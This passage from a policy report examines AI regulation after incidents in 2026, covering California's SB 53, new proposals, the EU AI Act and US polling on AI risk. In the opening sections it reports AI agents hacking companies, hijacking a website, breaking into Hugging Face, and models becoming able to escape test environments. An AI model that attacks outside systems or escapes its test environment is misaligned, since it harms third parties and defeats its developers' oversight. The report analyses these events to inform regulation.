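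Several other cases became public only after outsiders started asking. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it. Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website, also in May. Anthropic and Meta announced incidents after OpenAI had done so, which suggests that one company's disclosure makes the next one easier. These cases show that voluntary disclosure was often late, but they can't provide a rate of under-reporting because nobody knows how many incidents are still secret.

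OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity had begun by May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report described in detail what the agents did, but because of these limits it left out most of what a regulator would want to know about OpenAI.

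A risk report is harder to check than an incident report because it contains judgements as well as events. In November 2026 METR reviewed a risk report Anthropic had published in August and concluded that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

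METR's finding does not mean that Anthropic was dishonest. Research speed is difficult to measure, and it may have changed between August and November. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a reasonable, honest underestimate would not violate it. The case does show that checking a company's claims depends on access to its evidence. A state official with only the August report could not have found the error, and readers of METR's review have to trust METR because they can't see the evidence.

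### Administering SB 53

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, had predicted this difficulty. It points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

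The emergency office's one other source is the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send it, normally every three months. The state could have learned from these summaries that models were becoming able to escape a test environment. But developers choose what to assess, can propose a different schedule, and are not legally required to send the full assessment.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the most detailed study of how California is carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), in November. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain: companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. According to the study, the decisions that will shape the results for years include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their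 safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents.

All three are difficult under the present text. The law covers a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so officials would need to know the company's plans. A framework must address ten topics, including cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, but the law does not say how specific it must be on each. A company can cover cybersecurity by promising to "assess cyber risks regularly", which is too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has broken the promise.

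The official incident form is required to ask for only four things: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Staff can't rank reports by danger from these answers unless the company volunteers more detail. The office could add a few questions, such as whether the model reached systems outside the company, whether the developer or someone else detected the incident, and whether it could happen again soon.

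The study also reports that one of its writers has joined the California emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on its advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. It says that all three did their work on the study before moving. Few people understand the subject, so the regulator and the companies are bound to recruit from the same group, and a law that depends on independent experts has to allow for this.

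California has also used older, more general law. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and that its practices were a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes him as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

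No court has yet ruled on California's claims against OpenAI. The suit can cover conduct outside SB 53's definition of an incident, but the court's decision about what OpenAI should have done will come long after the event. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. If that is true, a duty to hand over records promptly might have helped more than a higher penalty.

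### Are California's new proposals an overcorrection?

Newsom had begun to change course before the lawsuit. On 18 September he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law within about two months, including some that he had vetoed in 2024. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Newsom wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts.

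The main proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. Outsiders would test models during training and development as well as at release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposals are not yet law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly.

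The reporting proposals respond most directly to the summer's failures, and they seem like an appropriate way for the law to adapt. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists proposals to broaden the range of reportable incidents, shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. Broadening the definition matters more than shortening the deadline, because an event outside the definition never has to be reported.

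Under some proposals, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. It might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. An auditor assigned by the state would feel less of that pressure and could refuse restrictions like those OpenAI placed on its investigators. Licensing auditors is also safer than licensing models, because a delay in approving one auditor doesn't stop a release if others are available.

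State baselines would fill a gap in SB 53, which allows companies to weaken their safety commitments as long as they publish and justify the changes. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute index which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain dangers. However, no state office has yet shown that it can write such baselines. The governor's statement also says that "all AI companies" must follow them. Read literally, that would include a three-person firm that sells a chatbot, so the bill will need a threshold like the one in SB 53.

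The shutdown power is less relevant to what happened. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and state officials could not have ordered a shutdown during an attack they did not know about. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and OpenAI had not refused. It could still be valuable in a much worse event. To be useful, it needs prompt reports and another proposed measure, that developers prove in advance they can shut their models down. It can't shut down copies that people have already downloaded.

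It is also the proposal that a hostile or opportunistic government could most easily misuse, for example by threatening to shut down a company that criticised it. A bill could reduce this danger by making each order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it, and by requiring the state to publish its reasons. Officials could still act fast, and a company would not have to wait years for a court to correct a mistake.

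Limits on self-improving AI go furthest beyond the summer's incidents. People in the industry, as well as campaigners, are concerned about automated research. IFP, an American think tank, describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it. But they wanted this done through international coordination, and a limit in one state might mainly move the work elsewhere. Companies could also escape the definition easily, because one that keeps a person approving each new design could say that humans are still involved. The proposal that developers disclose how much computation they use to automate AI research is a better start, because it would give the state some basis for setting a limit later.

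Public descriptions of this proposal are already simplifying it. The governor's statement describes a power to cap self-improvement, while Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) cites a supporter who describes it as a ban. Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, also used the announcement to attack Trump, which may make it harder to win Republican support for a similar federal law. The recommendations combine overdue repairs with new powers that still need definitions and limits. Legislators could pass the reporting and auditing changes before agreeing on the rest.

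### European powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

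European rules suit incidents of this kind better in one respect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, like California's law, sets reporting deadlines by severity. But the code puts serious cybersecurity breaches in their own category, with five days to report, so a company can't dismiss an attack merely because nobody was hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code.

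The Act's research exemption may give the companies a defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, although testing in "real world conditions" is not exempt. Some lawyers argue that the exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the tests behind the summer's incidents. If they are right, the Act is weakest before release, when the model is the company's most capable and outsiders know least about it.

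There are at least two answers to them. First, an exemption for models not yet on the market would not obviously cover GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack involved Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already public. Second, agents attacking a real company over the internet are no longer in a laboratory. This second answer is weaker than it sounds, because the phrase about real-world conditions was written with planned trials in mind, and OpenAI had not planned this attack.

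The Act's other provisions count somewhat against a broad exemption. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which would make little sense if every duty began at release. A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice could take years. Meanwhile, the Commission could examine whether a company's testing practices breach duties that plainly apply to models already on the market, such as the duty to manage systemic risks. Its small evaluation unit may not be able to pursue many such cases at once.

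### Laws in force without much enforcement

South Korea's government promised not to impose fines under the AI Basic Act for at least the first year, so that companies could prepare. This can be sensible if officials spend the year writing guidance and checking who is covered. But it also means the first year will provide little evidence about whether companies comply when they can be fined. EU member states had until August 2025 to name the national authorities that enforce their part of the AI Act, and many missed the deadline.

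The best figures on compliance come from an older and much narrower law. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices for job applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does.

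New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in 2025. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Hiring is very different from frontier AI, and the city's law covers thousands of employers rather than a few developers. But SB 53, like the city's law, lets a company decide whether its own conduct triggers a duty and depends on an office with many other responsibilities.

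Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code sets 1 January 2027 as the date for the Office of Emergency Services' first report to the legislature on critical safety incidents. If the report lists none, legislators will not be able to tell whether companies had nothing to report, read the definition narrowly or withheld incidents. The office could reduce this uncertainty with little effort by asking every large developer to state in writing that it had no such incident and to describe any events it considered reporting but did not. A false answer might then violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which would give the company's lawyers a reason to consider the question carefully.

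## Surveys and experiments on public messages about AI risk

Most voters would probably welcome Newsom's proposals, at least in general terms. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points from December 2025, and 12 per cent wanted less. But a legislature must choose a specific threshold, licence or reporting duty, and polls are much less informative about those choices.

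### The party gap depends on the question

Pew Research Center has some of the best samples, because it recruits people by drawing home addresses at random. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, while 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In October, after the summer's break-ins, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. The incidents seem to have changed how much people cared about AI more than their opinions of it. Navigator Research found that the share naming AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent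 in October, though 61 per cent named the cost of living.

Two surveys from the same few weeks of 2026 differ on how the parties compare in their support for regulating AI. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats favoured regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 citizens, 77 per cent of Democrats but only 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Some respondents probably treated the Annenberg question as a verdict on President Trump.

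The partisan gap on AI regulation is small by American standards. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters conducted for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether people worried more about too much regulation or too little. For business in general, 65 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans said too little. For AI, the shares were 71 and 62 per cent. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, likewise found that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI.

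### Three polls on state AI laws

In November 2025, some Republicans wanted to use the annual defence bill to block state AI laws. Three organisations polled Americans on the idea within about a week. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) came from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption. *National Tracking Poll* (2025) came from TechNet, a trade association of technology companies.

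| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose blocking state AI rules through a military spending bill | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| Demand Progress | States should or should not be able to make their own AI laws | 52% should, 35% should not |
| TechNet | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |

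TechNet's question offered no "don't know" option and made state regulation sound like fifty sets of orders. Some respondents to the question about the defence bill may have been opposed only because they dislike unrelated additions to military spending. Demand Progress also offered respondents a compromise, a federal minimum that states could exceed, and 53 per cent chose it over a single national standard. In TechNet's own poll, 70 per cent agreed that national standards could still let states address their residents' concerns. Many of those who chose a national policy therefore probably did not mean to stop states from passing laws.

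TechNet then asked the same people a dozen more questions, most of which contained arguments for a national policy, before repeating the original question. Support rose from 71 to 75 per cent, and TechNet put the higher figure at the top of its findings. The one-sided arguments therefore made much less difference than the choice of question.

None of these polls asked about a compute threshold, and someone who wants "more regulation" could favour a threshold of either 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP. Few people could give an informed answer anyway. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), only 24 per cent of respondents who had read no message knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

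Polls are somewhat more useful on licensing and reporting. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a survey in which 68 per cent supported a formal government review before the most advanced models could be widely released. But when Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33 per cent chose a new federal agency like the FDA, while 48 per cent chose independent experts. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave people arguments on both sides before asking about specific duties, and 74 per cent then wanted companies to tell the government on request how they had trained AI that makes decisions, with almost no difference between the parties. This is better evidence of public support for a reporting duty than answers to a one-line question, though it doesn't settle what a report should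 contain.

### Experiments that change the message

Researchers have run few good experiments on AI messages, and the largest one was about jobs rather than catastrophe. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

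| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The frightening message therefore changed opinions but did not produce more activists. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the differences in policy preferences had disappeared. A campaign that relies on a single burst of advertising before a vote should expect its effect on opinion to fade similarly.

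*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about catastrophic risk. It repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. This method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one might still increase support. In an earlier experiment with 1,200 Americans, every appeal about existential risk raised support for regulation, which suggests that even low-ranked messages can help. Appeals to fear raised people's sense of danger most, but appeals to hope raised support for regulation more, partly by making regulation seem likely to work.

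Extinction may also have become easier to believe in since Trippenbach and colleagues did their test. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which people rated a script moment by moment. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and conservatives began to take catastrophic risk seriously. Engagious published no percentages and also changed other parts of the script, so this is only a promising lead.

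Competition with China can reduce support for caution. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll whose wording made the downside of caution explicit. Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, even though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The two polls are nine months apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, also found in 2024 that the prospect of China taking the lead weakened support for restrictions.

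Evidence about endorsers is weaker still. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the statements differed, and separating the speaker's effect from the message's would require giving the same message to different speakers. The best analogy is a public health study by Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021), *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, which showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans endorsements of Covid vaccines. Those who saw Republican politicians' endorsements reported vaccination intentions 7 per cent higher than those who saw Democrats'. Vaccines were already a partisan subject, so endorsements might work differently for AI.

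### How a technical question becomes a loyalty test

A *party cue* is a signal from a party's leaders about what its supporters should think. It saves voters from having to judge a technical question themselves, but once the parties take opposite sides, agreeing with the other party can feel disloyal. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a generous or a strict welfare programme. When he told them which party backed it, liberals supported even the strict programme if Democrats did, and conservatives supported even the generous one if Republicans did. Most of the students thought they had judged the programme on its merits.

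American environmental policy became partisan over about two decades. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 without a dissenting vote, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it. McCright, Xiao and Dunlap (2014), in *Political polarization on support for government spending on environmental protection in the USA*, found that the gap between the parties' voters began to widen only in the early 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became sceptical of climate change partly in reaction to the Democrats they kept seeing in the news. If that is right, a party can turn its opponents' voters against a cause by championing it too visibly. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI, which gives them a reason to champion the issue visibly.

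AI has also become somewhat partisan, though the parties are about equally concerned about it. In 2025, 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The Democratic share had risen from 31 per cent in 2021, while the Republican share had fallen from 59 per cent in 2023. The parties do differ on trust, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence in each institution.

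| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

The change of president between the two surveys probably explains most of the reversal on government. The new gap over companies is a worse sign, because control of the companies did not change parties. The parties also disagree about some methods. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

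Demand Progress's poll suggests that party labels might widen such gaps. When asked about state AI laws with no party named, 57 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans wanted to let states legislate. In a later question, respondents were told that Republicans wanted to block state laws through the defence bill and that Democrats objected. This time 65 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans sided with the states, widening the gap from 10 points to 33. The later question also added arguments and the defence bill, so the labels may account for only part of the change.

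Trump has given Republicans mixed cues on AI safety. On 14 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters over the next two days, found that 73 per cent of Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of the president's work overall, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 42 per cent were unsure. In October Trump announced an AI task force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

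Cross-party alliances also make it harder for voters to tell which position their party favours. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, as Bailey recalls. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that Republican voters opposed the moratorium by 50 per cent to 31. *How new issues become polarized* attributes legislators' early agreement on AI partly to the lack of settled coalitions and party cues, but both are now forming. AI in late 2026 looks more like environmental policy in the 1980s than in the 2010s, in that voters share the broad aim and the parties are starting to divide over methods and whom to trust. Sponsors from both parties are therefore worth recruiting early, even for a bill that one party could pass alone.

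### Three claims about SB 1047

The 2024 campaign over California's SB 1047 turned conditional duties into short claims, which can be checked against the bill.

Venture capitalists who opposed the bill warned that founders could go to prison if someone misused their models. This was misleading about the original bill. Its safety certificates were made under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest mistake would not have led to prison. The warning was false about the final bill, because legislators removed the perjury clause in August and the version they passed enforced its safety duties through civil penalties.

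The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, in which companies publish models for anyone to download and alter. By then, the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not those others had downloaded. Li's broader worry was better founded, because developers also had to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm from altered versions of their models, which is hard once others can remove the safeguards.

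Wiener and other supporters said the bill required large companies to do only what they had already promised. This was roughly true of safety testing, but the companies had not agreed to the bill's yearly audits or to lawsuits by the attorney general.

Both of the opponents' claims had some basis in the text, and the prison claim came from a clause the bill did not need. Drafters should assume that opponents will keep quoting the first version of a bill after legislators amend it, and should leave out anything alarming that they would readily give up. How much the claims mattered is less clear. Newsom did not rely on the prison or kill switch claims in his veto message, though the campaign may have made a veto politically easier.

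### AI money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also influence lawmakers without persuading voters. Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

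Trippenbach and colleagues compare the AI industry's funds to those of the cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 a crypto fund spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. If AI funds use the same method, they could deter legislators from sponsoring safety bills by showing that sponsors face a well-funded opponent, even if voters' views on AI stay the same. A survey of public opinion would not detect this effect.

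### A pause, or a policy with conditions?

Campaigners disagree about whether to demand a simple measure, such as a pause or a ban, or a more exact policy with conditions attached. Supporters of simple demands can point to what the public remembers of a 2023 open letter. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but most later discussion kept only the word "pause". Even so, Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) found that more of the 2,444 adults surveyed supported a pause than opposed one.

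Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports that 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that AI should not be built until people can control it. In each party, 72 per cent supported compulsory safety tests before release. Battiston and colleagues' experiment also supports this side, since the balanced statement made people less willing to sign anything.

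Supporters of conditional proposals reply that a law needs more detail than a slogan, as the sponsors of the proposed superintelligence ban found when they had to write definitions. The Politico poll suggests that support for slowing down shrinks once someone mentions the cost. Engagious found that conservatives who distrusted "more regulation" were more receptive to specific measures such as incident reports. In Battiston and colleagues' study, 52 per cent of the people who signed a petition online chose the balanced one and 36 per cent the pessimistic one. These signers were only about 3 per cent of the sample, but they took an action beyond answering survey questions.

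However, the conditions in a message are easily lost. In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. Many headlines called the proposal a ban and left out these conditions.

The better evidence favours specific demands, provided they are short. Campaigners could test a proposal by deleting its conditions and asking whether they would accept what is left. "Report it when your AI attacks someone" would still be a reasonable law, but "License AI" would not be if the proposal was to license only models that fail a safety test. Someone who wants an indefinite halt loses little by saying "ban", but someone who wants a six-month delay should expect to explain repeatedly that it isn't a ban.

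### What experiments on voters leave out about lawmakers

Battiston and colleagues required people to correctly answer questions about a single statement before they could continue. A legislator, by contrast, hears from both sides for months, as well as from party leaders, donors and local employers, and can trade a vote on AI for something else.

Researchers have seldom studied lawmakers directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Legislators may also misread the public. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that state politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

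Public support may not decide a vote even if lawmakers know about it. Demand Progress found that 46 per cent of voters would be less likely to support a member of Congress who backed blocking state AI laws, and 30 per cent more likely. But this is easy to say in a survey that mentions no other issue. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman who opposes a blanket moratorium, told NOTUS that he did not think voters would turn against his party over it. Within months of the 99–1 vote, as the Daily Herald reports, the White House was again urging Congress to preempt state laws, although polls had shown little public support for doing so.

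A more direct experiment would send randomly chosen legislators different briefings and record their amendments and votes. Congress has only 535 voting members, who talk to each other and rarely vote on an important AI bill, so such an experiment could detect only large effects.
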